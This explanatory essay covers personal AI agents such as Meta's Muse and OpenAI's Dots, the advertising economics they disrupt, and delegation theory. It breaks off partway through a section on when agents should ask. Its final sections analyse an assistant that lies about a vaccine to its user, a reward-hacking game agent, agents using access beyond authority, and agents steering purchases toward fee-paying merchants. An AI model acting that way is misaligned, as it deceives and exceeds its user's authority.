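# Personal AI agents, the advertising business and the risks of delegation

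## What personal AI agents are, and how advertising pays for the services they use

A personal AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for one person across that person's accounts and the web, even while the person is away. It can read mail, compare offers, fill in forms, book travel and make payments. Unlike the chatbots that became common after 2022, which answer a question and then wait for the next one, a personal agent keeps working towards a goal, sometimes for days, and may start work without a request. Large technology companies began offering these agents to the public in the autumn of 2026. The best known are Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots.

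The services these agents visit, such as search engines, online shops and news sites, earn much of their money by showing people advertisements. When an agent loads the same pages, nobody is looking at them.

### How an agent works

The core of a personal AI agent is a large language model, a program that produces text in response to text. The model cannot open an inbox or press a button on its own, so an ordinary program around it, which engineers often call a harness, does this. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of tools (search the web, read a message, open a page, click, send), with the input each tool needs. The model replies with a plan and a call to one of the tools. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends everything back, and the model plans again using the result. This repeats until the model produces a finished answer or a question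 for the user, or until the process reaches a limit on time or cost.

Shunyu Yao and colleagues set out this alternation of reasoning and acting in *ReAct* (2022) and tried it in several settings, including a simulated online shop. The loop makes it possible for an agent to carry out tasks in which each action depends on the result of the last. That dependence also lets errors carry forward. If the agent picks up the wrong order number at the second step, every later step uses it unless some result along the way exposes the error.

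Many chatbots already run a loop like this one. A personal agent adds several components, and the connected accounts matter most. Thesis9's *Does ChatGPT Plus Have a Dot Now?* (2026) lists mail and calendars from Google, Microsoft or iCloud, files in Google Drive, and plugins for health and finances. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*, reports that a dot, OpenAI's personal agent, can reach more than 4,000 apps. Connecting an account gives the agent access, which is what it is technically able to see or do. Authority is what the user has agreed it may do, and the two can differ greatly. Someone who connects a mailbox so that the agent will watch for bills may also have enabled it to send email in their name, without agreeing to that.

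A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the harness also stores notes about the person's preferences and past decisions and adds the relevant ones to the model's input. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, a dot starts with what ChatGPT's memory already holds about the user.

A task can start with a message from the user, at a scheduled time such as every morning, or in response to an event. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe a feature, introduced on 29 September, that starts a task the user has already described when something changes in a connected app. Dots also search for ways to help when they have no assignment. Riley reports that their connections are read-only during that search, so a dot can read the user's mail but not answer it.

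The work runs on a computer in the provider's data centre, so it continues after the user closes the app. Finally, agents have approval steps, where they must get the user's consent before acting. *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse* (Forlini, 2026) gives changing a password, permanently deleting data and installing software as actions that require approval. Users can add their own rules about what needs permission.

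### A refund on a television

*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's announcement of 2 December 2026, illustrates most of these mechanisms with a small example. A user bought a television a few weeks ago, and its price has since dropped by $300. The dot notices the drop, checks the store's price-match policy (a shop's promise to pay back the difference in such cases), and starts a refund request once the user approves. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) points out that the user must first have connected an inbox.

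OpenAI describes the job in one sentence. An agent loop would need roughly the steps below to do it, though the product may run them in a different order.

| Step | What the agent does | What it reads | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starts a routine check, on a schedule or after an event | Stored notes on the user's goals | No new request; the user connected the inbox earlier |
| 2 | Searches the inbox for recent purchases | Order confirmation: shop, model number, price, date, order number | No new request |
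| 3 | Looks up today's price | The shop's product page | No new request |
| 4 | Finds the price-match policy | Time limit, exclusions, how to claim | No new request |
| 5 | Compares the order with the policy | Results of steps 2 to 4 | No new request |
| 6 | Tells the user about the $300 and proposes a claim | The user's reply | **The agent asks here** |
| 7 | Files the claim by form, chat or email | The claim page, perhaps behind a login | Covered by the answer at step 6, except perhaps the login |
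| 8 | Watches for the shop's answer and reports back | New mail | No new request |

The agent asks for approval only when it is ready to make the claim. By then it has already gone through the user's mail and visited the shop's site, using access the user granted once, possibly weeks before. The approval also relies on the agent's own summary. If the cheaper television is a slightly different model, or the policy excludes clearance sales, the user will find out only by redoing steps 2 to 5. Time limits of two to four weeks are common in American retail, so a television bought "a few weeks ago" may or may not still qualify.

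It is also a favorable example, because a rejected claim does the user almost no harm and the user clearly wants the $300 back. Thesis9 rightly describes OpenAI's examples as illustrations of what the company says the product can do, not independent test results.

### Muse, Dots and similar products

Meta released Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026, for people aged 18 and over. It runs on Meta's Muse Spark model. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) described it as looking like a text thread with a contact, and people can also use it inside WhatsApp (Meta, 2026). A user might ask it to send an email or find a deal. According to Schenck's *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (2026), Muse then makes its own plan and carries it out once authorised.

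Muse can read mail, book travel, fill in forms, negotiate, pay by card and turn a saved recipe video into a shopping list, according to *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026). It also makes suggestions unprompted, and TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* notes that users can adjust how proactive it is. Purchases can go through Link, a service from the payments company Stripe that issues single-use card numbers. Muse is free for most people, and Meta says it contains no advertising.

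OpenAI followed on 29 September with Dots, which run on its GPT-6 Astra model and were aimed more at work than at errands. At first they were only for subscribers to its more expensive plans, which cost at least $100 a month for a personal account. On 2 December OpenAI opened them to ChatGPT Plus, the $20 tier. Riley reports that when one outside tester forgot to bill a publication, the dot noticed, prepared the invoice and held it for approval. The journalist Casey Newton's dot turned down a radio interview that clashed with the calendar and helped complete an insurance form by finding the lease and looking things up on city websites, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a news summary of Newton's own account. These are single cases from people with early access, and they show what a dot can do when it works well.

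Dots have been able to shop since November, when OpenAI added a payment feature called ChatGPT Wallet for some American subscribers. According to OpenAI's *Poznámky k vydaniu* (2026), the Slovak edition of its release notes, the user sees the merchant, items, total and card before a dot pays, then authorises the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. The shop receives a substitute card number. Some websites may refuse purchases by agents, and OpenAI warns that approval does not confirm an order.

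Under assistance, software draws up a shortlist and the person picks from it. Under delegation, the software picks, even if the person then approves the purchase on that screen. A user who asks a dot for a sweater and confirms the one it has put in the basket has delegated the choice. The same products support either arrangement, depending on what the user asks for.

Instinct is a messaging-based agent for personal use, and Forlini counts it among the rivals of Dots. OpenClaw is open-source software that people can run on their own machines and instruct through ordinary chat apps. In *Vibe Check*, Shipper (2026) groups it with Dots and Muse as agents that retain context and keep working over time.

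The idea of a personal agent is older than the products. In 1994 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at the MIT Media Lab, published *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload*, about programs that learned how a person sorted mail or scheduled meetings by watching them do it. Maes's mail agent gave each prediction a confidence level and compared it with two thresholds set by the user. It had a recognisable approval step, making a suggestion when its confidence passed the lower threshold and acting by itself only when it passed the higher one. Nicholas Negroponte, the lab's co-founder, described a more famous version in *Being Digital* (1995), a digital butler who answers the telephone, knows the callers and can tell when to disturb the employer. Maes expected trust to grow slowly, as the user watched the agent's guesses improve. The agents of 2026 skip most of that gradual process, because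 a language model can attempt a task on the first day, from one line of instruction, without ever having seen its user perform it.

### How advertising pays for search, feeds, shops and news

Online advertising sells people's attention, mostly by auction and mostly one viewer at a time. A search engine holds an auction whenever someone types a query that advertisers have bid on. Each advertiser's bid is the most it will pay for a click. The engine multiplies the bid by its estimate of how likely a person is to click the ad, and ranks the ads by the result.

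Suppose seller A bids $2.00 per click and the engine predicts that 5 in 100 viewers will click, while seller B bids $3.00 and the engine predicts 2 in 100. Showing A's ad once is worth up to 10 cents and showing B's is worth up to 6, so A gets the top place despite the lower bid. In the textbook second-price version of the auction, A pays only if somebody clicks, and then pays just enough to stay ahead of B, which is 6 cents divided by 0.05, or $1.20. Real auctions add minimum prices and scores for the quality of the ad and the page it links to, but they still use the prediction of how many people will click.

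A's bid of $2.00 comes from sales records. If A makes a $40 margin on each sale and one in twenty people who click buys, a click is worth $2.00. To learn these figures, advertisers place a small piece of code on the page that confirms an order. The code reports the purchase to the advertising company, which tries to match it to an earlier click or view by the same person. A can then see that 1,000 clicks at $1.20 each cost $1,200 and led to 50 sales with a total margin of $2,000, so it will keep advertising. If the matching fails, the sales still happen but the ads seem not to have caused them, and A will probably lower its bid.

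Social media companies auction ad places in a feed in a similar way and usually charge per thousand views. They use a person's past behaviour to estimate which ad that person is likely to act on. They can sell more ads when people spend more time scrolling, so they have an incentive to maximise that time.

Marketplaces such as Amazon earn money by taking a commission on sellers' sales and by selling sponsored placements, which are paid positions or labels in a list of results. Sellers generally pay for these by the click. A high position is valuable because shoppers look at the first few results far more than at the rest.

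Publishers have less information about their readers and rely more on middlemen. When a reader opens an article, the page sends out a description of the empty ad space and any data it has on the visitor. Automated bidders respond within about a tenth of a second, and the winner's ad appears. At $5 per thousand views, one view brings in half a cent before the middlemen take their share. The industry's usual standard counts a display ad as viewable if at least half of it is on screen for one second. Many publishers also use affiliate links, which earn them a commission when a reader clicks through to a shop and buys something. Android Authority, which published Keverenge's article on Dots, carries a notice that it may earn money from such links.

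### Where the human viewer drops out

A personal agent breaks into this chain at several places, and the damage differs from one to the next.

When an agent searches the web, it can fetch results as plain text through a programming interface, which may include no ads. It can also open the ordinary results page in a browser. The auction then runs and the ads load, but the estimate that 5 people in 100 will click was made for human users, and no person is viewing the page. If the agent follows a sponsored link anyway, the advertising company has to decide whether to count the click as valid. Its rules normally class clicks by software as invalid, and advertisers don't pay for the ones the company detects. Those rules date from a time when software that clicked on ads was mostly fraudulent, but some agents now click on behalf of real buyers.

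The loss is simpler for publishers. If an agent reads vacuum cleaner reviews from six newsrooms and reports the best one, it has used their work, but its user has seen none of their ads and followed none of their affiliate links. The ads might still count as viewable, because a browser on a cloud computer can display half an ad on its virtual screen for one second with nobody watching.

Marketplaces still earn their commission when an AI agent does the shopping. But they may not be able to charge as much for sponsored placements, which were valuable because tired people with small screens tend to look at only the first few results. An agent can easily read hundreds. Shops also lose the chance to show the buyer other products before checkout.

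The feed is the least exposed, because people open Instagram largely for its own sake and have no use for an agent that watches videos for them. In the recipe example above, the user has already watched the video, with whatever ads surrounded it, before Muse writes the shopping list. The user is absent only afterwards, from the search for ingredients and from the grocer's pages. But advertisers still judge feed ads by the sales they produce. When a person sees an ad on a phone and an agent makes the purchase later, from a different computer and with a substitute card number, the advertiser has less information to connect the two and may not credit the ad with the sale.

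People still take part at the start and end of the task. They write the instruction, and a person who asks for a particular brand of running shoe may well be doing so because of advertising. Under assistance, they also see a shortlist, which could in principle carry sponsored placements like any other list of results. Under delegation, they see a Wallet screen with one merchant, the items, a total and a card. By then the agent has finished comparing sellers, and no person has seen the ones it passed over.

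## Economic theory: advertising when software does the choosing

A sponsored placement is worth the extra chance of a sale multiplied by the seller's margin. Suppose a hotel makes $60 on a booking. It gets a booking from 1 search in 100 when it appears in its ordinary position, far down the results, and from 4 in 100 when it appears at the top. The placement adds 3 bookings per 100 searches, so the hotel can afford to pay up to $1.80 each time it appears at the top.

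Those extra bookings exist because of search cost, the time and effort a buyer spends finding and comparing offers. A person who spent two minutes on each of 80 hotels would need more than two and a half hours, but an agent can read all the listings at very little expense. If the agent then books whichever hotel best fits the instruction, the advertised hotel might get 2 bookings per 100 searches from its ordinary position and 2.1 from the top, which makes the placement worth 6 cents. The hotel then has almost no reason to pay for the position, even though it may be selling as many rooms as before, or more.

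This argument assumes that the agent reads every listing and ignores its position. Real agents only partly fit this assumption, since those tested in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) had biases of their own.

### The case that agents undercut advertising

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, was early to predict that AI agents would replace search and shopping sites. "You'll never go to a search site again," he told an audience in May 2023, according to Reuters' *Bill Gates says top AI agent will replace search, shopping sites* (2023). That November, in *AI is about to completely change how you use computers*, he wrote that agents would replace search sites because they would be better at finding and summarising information, and many shopping sites because they would look for the best price without being limited to a few vendors. He expected search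 advertising, social networking with advertising, shopping and productivity software to become one business.

Gates thought some agents would be free and carry advertising, but that people would pay for most of them, which would give companies a reason to serve the user instead of an advertiser. That incentive depends on users paying, which is not a safe assumption, since Muse is free for most people.

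In *AI Will Shrink the Size of the Advertising Market* (2023), Rob Leathern repeated a forecast he first made in 2016. Advertisers don't know what a given person owns, needs or can afford, so they pay to reach many people who will never buy. An assistant that has this information can let through only the offers that fit. Leathern imagined sellers paying a user's assistant to listen to a pitch, but he did not expect these payments to make up for the lost advertising.

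*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) starts from Ronald Coase's idea that the cost of using markets (learning prices, negotiating, writing contracts, checking that the other side delivers) explains much of how an economy is organised. AI agents could do most of this work cheaply. The paper predicts that sophisticated agents will resist nudges, as well as advertising that carries neither information nor a signal of quality. An agent could still learn from a notice that a hotel has opened or cut its rates, or from a costly launch campaign, which may be a sign that the seller expects buyers to come back. Agents would also cut into profits that depend on buyers' mistakes, such as choosing a phone contract that doesn't match how much they use their phones. Sellers would then gain more by improving their products than by promoting them. The paper discloses that one of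 its five authors, Andrey Fradkin, works for Amazon.

Shahidi and colleagues are less sure that buyers will pay less. Many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, but it largely did not. Sellers may respond to capable agents by hiding the full price in more elaborate ways. Where products differ, easier search can even raise prices, because a buyer who has found a close match is less willing to switch.

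Congestion is another problem. If 1,000 travellers each have an agent ask 80 hotels for a quote, every hotel receives 1,000 enquiries and gets on average 12 or 13 bookings. Employers already have a similar problem with job applications written by AI. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to charge for or limit actions that have become too easy. With charges, some buyers' agents would pay to reach sellers, the reverse of advertising today.

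Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, consider agents that have an imperfect idea of what their users want. They describe a model by Annie Liang in which AI stand-ins search an unlimited pool of possible partners for their users. When a good match depends on enough different traits, even small errors in how the stand-in represents its user make the result worse than if the user had met just two people in person. Making search much easier therefore doesn't guarantee a good choice. In the hotel example above, the order of the listings may matter less without the choice getting any better.

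Agents' errors also affect prices. In a large market, these errors cancel out if they are independent and unbiased. If millions of agents are biased towards the same marketplace, or if someone manipulates them all in the same way, demand no longer reflects what people want. But Hadfield and Koh also cite work in which agents' distorted choices lower prices enough to leave consumers better off despite the mistakes.

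Hadfield and Koh argue that deploying agents favours large firms, because agents produce data as they work, and a firm can use that data to improve them and copy each improvement to all of them at once. They add that a large firm need not have market power, and that market power need not harm consumers. But if only a few providers supply personal agents, those providers will influence which hotels millions of people stay in, and hotels will have a strong reason to pay them.

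### When sellers pay the agent instead

The main reply to the case above is that the payment moves to whoever now makes the choice. A simple ranking rule shows how. Let the agent give each offer a score:

score = value to the user + w × fee from the merchant

The value to the user is what the offer is worth to that person minus its price. The fee is a transaction fee that the merchant pays the agent's provider when the agent makes a sale. The weight w is how much user value the agent will give up for one more dollar in fees.

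Suppose an agent scores each hotel by its value to the user plus w times the fee the hotel pays the agent's provider. Hotel A is worth $40 to the user and pays no fee. Hotel B is worth $34 and pays $12. A scores 40 and B scores 34 + 12w, so the agent picks B once w exceeds 0.5. The user then gets $6 less value and the provider collects $12. The loss is hard to notice, because B is a decent hotel at a fair price and the user may never see A.

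Hotel A can respond. At a weight of 1, B scores 46, so A can win the booking back by offering a fee of just over $6. The user gets the better hotel again, and the provider collects a payment that might once have gone to a search engine for a sponsored placement. The hotels will probably try to recover such fees through their room rates. *Algorithm Transparency and Search Manipulation* (2026) contains a more formal version of this contest. Two firms offer a platform a commission per sale, and the platform then designs the algorithm that displays their products. The firms vary their offers at random so that neither can reliably outbid the other by a small amount, and the platform's income depends on how much the weaker bidder would pay for favourable display. The result holds only if the platform is free to adjust its display to the offers.

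How a provider earns its money affects both the fee and the weight. With a pure subscription, all fees are zero and the provider earns the same whichever hotel the agent picks, so the agent chooses A. If a provider charges a subscription and also takes fees, only the risk of losing subscribers limits the weight. Someone who pays $20 a month and would otherwise stay for two years brings in $480 before costs. Steering that person to hotel B for $12 is profitable if it raises the chance that they cancel by less than 2.5 percentage points, and a user who never sees hotel A has little reason to cancel.

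Transaction fees can distort the choice only when they differ between merchants. If both hotels pay $8, each score rises by the same amount and A still wins. But even a uniform commission of 10% produces different fees when prices differ. If A costs $150 and B costs $200, B pays $5 more and wins once the weight exceeds 1.2. Merchants that pay nothing are at the greatest disadvantage, so it is worth knowing which merchants pay a provider.

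The effect of advertising depends on whether the user or the agent makes the final choice. If hotel B buys a labelled place on a shortlist, some users will still pick hotel A. When the agent chooses, an advertisement can earn its cost only by changing what the agent picks, and it differs from a transaction fee mainly in when the merchant pays. The influence can also occur before the agent ranks any options. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) gives the example of an agent that queries Expedia instead of Booking.com, or the reverse. The user does not see that choice, which limits the hotels the agent can consider afterwards.

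None of this pays the publishers whose reviews the agent reads. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) describes a conflict in which publishers want agents to show their ads, agent providers earn nothing from doing so, and users prefer answers without ads. It suggests a revenue split between publisher and provider, or a law requiring agents to carry the ads, like the rules that make some broadcasters carry certain channels. It acknowledges that both would be difficult. Revenue sharing would require a separate deal between every publisher and every provider.

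A platform could instead sell information to the agent. *Pricing Information in Search with Nonobligatory Inspection* (Zhang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models a buyer who can purchase a report on each option or choose without one. In one example, there are two options, each equally likely to be worth 0, 5 or 10. Picking blindly gives the buyer 5 on average. With a report on one option, the buyer keeps it if it is worth 10 and takes the other if it is worth 0, which raises the average to 6.67. Knowing both values would raise it to 7.22, so the platform can earn at most 2.22 from this buyer. Because the buyer can choose an option without its report, a report is worth paying for only if it might change the decision. The platform would therefore earn nothing from reports on a product everyone already understands, however popular it is, a limit that does not apply to sponsored placements.

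### Why prices can rise even when the ranking is right

An agent with a weight of zero ranks purely by value to the user. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) shows that such an agent can push prices up, because sellers change their prices once they know how buyers will choose.

The model has three products, A, B and C, in descending order of quality. A platform hosts two of them and takes a fixed percentage of their sales. Another seller offers the third elsewhere, where shoppers find it only with AI. Shoppers differ in how much they would pay for a unit of quality. This amount, θ (theta), is spread evenly across shoppers between zero and a maximum. A product of quality q and price p is truly worth θq − p to a shopper.

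When people in the model compare two products, the attribute that differs more in proportion, price or quality, stands out, and they give the other less weight. Economists call this salience distortion. If one kettle costs three times as much as another and is only twice as good, the price stands out. The model multiplies the neglected attribute by δ (delta), a number between 0.5 and 1. In every equilibrium Guo and colleagues describe where people compare two products, price stands out, so shoppers act as if each product were worth δθq − p rather than θq − p.

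Both kinds of AI know each shopper's θ and can reach all three products. Under assistance, the software shortlists the two products with the highest true value, and the shopper compares them, with the usual distortion. Under delegation, it picks the best product and the shopper only approves or declines. Sellers know which system is in use when they set their prices, and each charges everyone the same price.

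The table below applies the formulas of Guo and colleagues to invented numbers, with qualities of 5, 3 and 1, a maximum θ of $100 and δ = 0.5, the strongest distortion the model allows. Consumer surplus is the true value of what people buy minus what they pay. The last two columns are averages over all shoppers, including those who buy nothing.

| Arrangement | Price of A | Price of B | Price of C | Sales on the platform | Consumer surplus |
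|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, platform hosts A and C | $105.26 | not found | $10.53 | $58.17 | $144.74 |
| No AI, platform hosts A and B | $58.82 | $17.65 | not found | $39.79 | $191.18 |
| Assistance | $60.76 | $21.52 | $3.38 | $37.17 hosting A and C; $42.27 hosting A and B | $189.79 |
| Delegation | $115.00 | $30.00 | $5.00 | $66.50 hosting A and C; $75.13 hosting A and B | $154.75 |

When the platform hosts A and C, assistance makes B appear between them, and the prices of A and C fall sharply. Shoppers gain, as most people would hope, and the platform loses.

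When it hosts A and B, assistance raises both of their prices. C now appears on the shortlist of shoppers who care little about quality. To win some of them, B would have to cut its price to about $16 for everyone, including the better-paying shoppers it already serves. That would bring in $5.14 per shopper in the market, against $5.36 if B charges $21.52 and gives up the shoppers who care little about quality. B therefore charges the higher price, and A, facing a more expensive rival, charges more too. The result depends on B having a single price. A seller that could charge each person a different amount would have no reason to give up those shoppers.

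Delegation raises the price of A for another reason. Shoppers comparing products themselves counted quality at half its worth, so A could not charge much for being better. The agent counts quality in full, so A can charge much more before the agent chooses B. Shoppers who undervalue quality overreact to price, which keeps prices down for everyone, and an agent that corrects their mistake removes this pressure. In this example, the platform does far better with delegation than with assistance, and consumers as a group do far worse. Guo and colleagues prove that the platform never earns less from delegation than from assistance in the cases they can compare, provided it hosts both A and B.

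The platform and its customers can still both gain. If the platform hosted A and C before, delegation raises its sales from $58.17 to $66.50 and consumer surplus from $144.74 to $154.75. But about 53% of shoppers were already buying A, and each now pays $9.74 more for it. The shoppers who gain are mostly those who used to buy C because its price drew their attention. For example, a shopper with a θ of $45 got $34.47 of value from C and gets $110 from A once the agent chooses. For both the platform and consumers to gain, B must also be good enough to help consumers without threatening A's premium. With the other numbers fixed, that means a quality of roughly 2.7 to 3.3.

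If the platform hosted A and B before, delegation can never make both sides better off. Assistance can, but only if B has given up the cheap end of the market and is close enough in quality to C. In the example above, consumer surplus falls from $191.18 to $189.79, and with the other numbers fixed, assistance would not benefit both sides at any quality of B.

Guo and colleagues also find what they call an alignment paradox, in which a shopper can end up worse off even though an assistant ranks every product correctly and the best product gets cheaper. Suppose the qualities are 11, 10.2 and 10, δ is 0.6 and the platform hosts A and C. Without AI, A costs $38.82 and C costs $17.65. One shopper would pay $46 for a unit of quality but, distracted by price, treats it as worth only $27.60. A is one unit better than C and costs $21.17 more, so the shopper buys A.

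With the assistant, A's price falls to $25.59, and the shortlist shows it next to B, which costs $3.18. A now costs $22.41 more than B and is only 0.8 units better. That difference in quality is worth $36.80 to the shopper, but they value it at $22.08, 33 cents less than the difference in price, and so buy B. This leaves them $1.16 worse off than before the assistant arrived, whereas staying with A would have left them $13.23 better off.

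The effect is small here. About 2% of shoppers lose, none by more than $1.71, and consumers as a group gain. Delegating the choice to an agent also leaves this shopper worse off, by $3.28 compared with having no AI. The comparison never misleads the agent, which correctly picks B, but sellers know this and charge more, so the shopper pays $5.31.

Most of these results depend on salience distortion. If shoppers weighed price and quality correctly, assistance and delegation would lead to the same prices and purchases. The model also assumes that the AI has perfect information about each person's tastes, that production costs are zero, and that nobody pays for a better rank. The last assumption limits what the model can show about advertising, but it does show that a platform's income can change a great deal even if nobody pays the agent.

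### Cheaper search and what shoppers learn from one another

Guo and colleagues study a single round of shopping. Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets*, study a long sequence of shoppers who arrive one at a time and learn from the record left by earlier shoppers. Their example is hiring a caterer. A caterer meets a customer's need only if it passes a series of checks. With some effort, the customer can run some of these in advance, such as whether the caterer is free that day. The customer learns the results of others, such as whether the food is good, only at the event.

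Each shopper works out whether a caterer is worth investigating. With one check in advance, the calculation is

net benefit = (value × chance that the event goes well) − price − (cost of the check ÷ chance of passing it)

The cost of a check is divided by the share of checks that succeed because the customer may have to check several caterers before one passes. Suppose the job is worth $100 to the keenest customer, the price is $50, the event goes well 80% of the time, and a check costs $10. If the record suggests that half of all checks succeed, the expected cost of checking is $20. The net benefit is then $10 ($80 − $50 − $20), and the customer goes ahead.

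If the caterer has an unlucky start and a pass rate of only a quarter on its record, the net benefit of checking it falls to minus $10. Customers then stop checking, so nothing corrects the record. If an agent could do the same check for $2, the net benefit would still be $22, customers would keep checking, and the caterer's record could recover. Lucier and colleagues prove that, in their model, cutting the cost of the same checks never reduces the number of firms that shoppers come to know accurately or lowers shoppers' long-run benefit.

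Agents can also ask more questions before a purchase, such as whether a caterer can accommodate a guest with an allergy the menu doesn't mention. The answers help the person asking, but the effect on later customers depends on what the platform records. If it records only that the caterer failed the buyer's check, later customers can't tell whether the caterer couldn't accommodate the allergy or was already booked. A good caterer will also fail more often when it faces more questions, and its record may get so bad that customers stop considering it. Lucier and colleagues construct markets in which, for this reason, more informative search leaves shoppers worse off in the long run.

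They also ran simulations with 15 firms, five checks and 5,000 shoppers. With all five checks available before purchase, an average of 13.3 firms remained at the end if shoppers could see each check's result, and 6.7 if they could see only whether a firm had passed overall. But more informative search raised shoppers' benefit under both kinds of record in these simulations, so the harm is possible but perhaps not common. In an extension where firms set their own prices, more informative search can also hurt consumers by weakening competition, which fits Guo and colleagues' findings on delegation.

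The results depend on shoppers relying on a shared record and never trying a doubtful firm just to help later shoppers. Firms in the model can't advertise. If they could, a good caterer that everyone had wrongly given up on would have a strong reason to pay for another chance, and later customers would benefit. Paid prominence is therefore most likely to keep some value where feedback is crude and a few bad results can stop shoppers from trying a seller, even if agents can read every listing.

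## Theory of delegation: why short instructions lead to unwanted actions

The shopping model by Guo, Xu and Zhang assumes that the agent knows its user's tastes exactly. A real user types something like "Sort out my trip to my sister's wedding in Denver, and keep it cheap." This leaves out whether a 5 a.m. flight is acceptable, which card to use, and whether the agent may write to the sister. The agent has to settle each of these questions, and may settle them in ways the user would never have agreed to.

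Economists describe delegation as a principal-agent problem. A principal gives a task to an agent, who may not act as the principal would like and usually has information the principal lacks. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies this theory to AI, along with agency law, the body of law on people who act for others. Both developed around human agents such as employees, brokers and lawyers. The principal can check the agent's work, but checking takes time, and checking everything can leave little reason to delegate.

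### Why every instruction has gaps

In theory, a principal could avoid trouble with a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that sets the agent's reward for every action in every possible circumstance. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why people can hardly ever write one. Nobody can foresee every circumstance, and it takes time to think through even the foreseeable ones. Some of what matters is hard to describe clearly or to verify afterwards. People also leave gaps on purpose, because they expect to know more later. Even a seemingly complete order, such as one for 100 pounds of peas to be delivered next Tuesday for $200, leaves out exceptions. The parties presumably don't expect the seller to deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or the buyer to pay for rotten peas.

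Booking a trip to Denver involves far more choices than buying peas. Even ten choices with three options each, such as flight time, airport, bags and hotel district, allow 59,049 different trips. Ranking them all would take a user longer than booking the trip.

Developers use formulas called reward functions to score an AI system's behaviour during training. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that errors in these formulas are routine and largely unavoidable, for much the same reasons that contracts have gaps. In one well-known case, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points. The program scored highly by circling a group of targets and never finished the race. A personal agent gets a sentence from its user instead of a formula, and that sentence also has gaps.

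Adding a precise requirement doesn't always help. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on work by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that rewarding the part of a job that is easy to measure can pull effort away from the rest. A school that pays teachers by test scores may get more test practice and less creative problem-solving, so a flat salary can work better. Similarly, the price of a flight is easier to measure than whether the traveler arrives rested enough to enjoy a wedding. An agent that concentrates on "keep it cheap" may save $40 by booking a flight that reaches Denver at one in the morning.

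Human assistants work from equally short instructions and usually cope. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot and a human worker who each have to carry boxes across a room where a vase now stands in the way. The robot's reward depends only on the boxes, so it has no reason to avoid the vase. The worker's contract doesn't mention vases either, but the worker walks round it, because breaking it would make people angry and the worker might lose money or the job. Lawyers call such unwritten obligations implied terms. They come from norms that both sides share, and they depend on the circumstances. If the boxes hold medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need, the worker should probably let the vase break, unless the patients consider the vase sacred.

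An AI agent has to infer these terms. This is easier than it was in 2018, because a large language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing and can probably work out that people don't want their vases broken. It has much less information about a particular family. A human assistant who had worked for the user for years would know that missing the rehearsal dinner would cause a row, but an agent can infer this only if the user's mail or its stored notes point to it.

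Human workers also have something to lose. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) argues that delegation to people is more stable because they know their conduct can affect their own future, whereas the consequences of an AI system's action fall outside the process that selected it. Profit shares and performance pay won't solve this problem because, as Kolt points out, they rely on self-interest, which AI agents arguably lack. Developers might be able to program an agent to care about its own resources, but that would create the kind of conflict of interest that agency law is supposed to control.

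### Four kinds of failure

An agent with the Denver task could misread the user's wishes, cause harmful side effects, treat access as permission to act, or put its provider's interests ahead of the user's. These are separate problems, and a remedy for one may not fix another.

The late flight is a case of an agent misreading what its user wants. This often happens because a preference has changed or applies only in some circumstances. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024) describes a hypothetical scheduling assistant that has learned that its user likes to meet people in restaurants. During a pandemic the user would rather not, but the assistant keeps booking restaurants and even lies about a vaccine to get the user to go. The lie makes this an extreme case, but an agent working from last year's notes could make the same booking without deceiving anyone. Agents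 make fewer such mistakes when they have better information about the user or ask the user what they want.

An agent causes a harmful side effect when it gets the user what they wanted but damages something the instruction didn't mention. For example, it might find an ideal flight and cancel a client meeting to make room for it. Telling agents to change as little as possible does not solve this in general, because the task itself requires changes. The agent has to consider how its plan affects everything else in the user's life, but it may have no record of how important the client is.

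The mailbox connection that lets the agent find the invitation may also let it write to the sister and ask her to move the dinner. If the agent did so, it would be using access without authority. Human agents face the same limit. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Tamar Frankel, who observed that people entrusted with power are allowed to use it for fewer purposes than they could. Software tends to obscure the difference between access and authority, because a user typically grants access once, on a settings screen, while authority depends on the task.

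*Overlaying Governance* (2026) criticises standards such as OAuth 2.0, a common way of connecting accounts, for treating delegation as a fixed token of consent. It proposes something closer to a contract, with limits on scope and time. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, similarly proposes that, for high-stakes work, an agent should get permission only when it needs it, for one task, and for particular operations such as reading certain records. An agent that hands part of the task to another agent would pass on only the permissions for that part. This would reduce the damage an agent can do, but it can't settle every question of authority, because an agent with permission to send email could use it to ask the hotel a polite question or the bride an embarrassing one.

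With divided loyalty, unlike the other failures, the agent may understand the user perfectly and still book a worse hotel because the hotel pays the provider a transaction fee. Kolt finds only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own. The more immediate problem is that profit-making companies build them. A longer instruction won't help much, since the user can hardly list every way a provider might profit from the trip.

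### When an agent should ask

An agent that is unsure can ask. Kolt notes that American agency law sometimes obliges human agents to seek clarification, but that doing so costs the principal something and reduces the value of delegating. A simple rule compares the benefit of a question with its cost. The agent should ask if

(chance the user would object) × (harm) × (chance the user notices) > cost of interrupting

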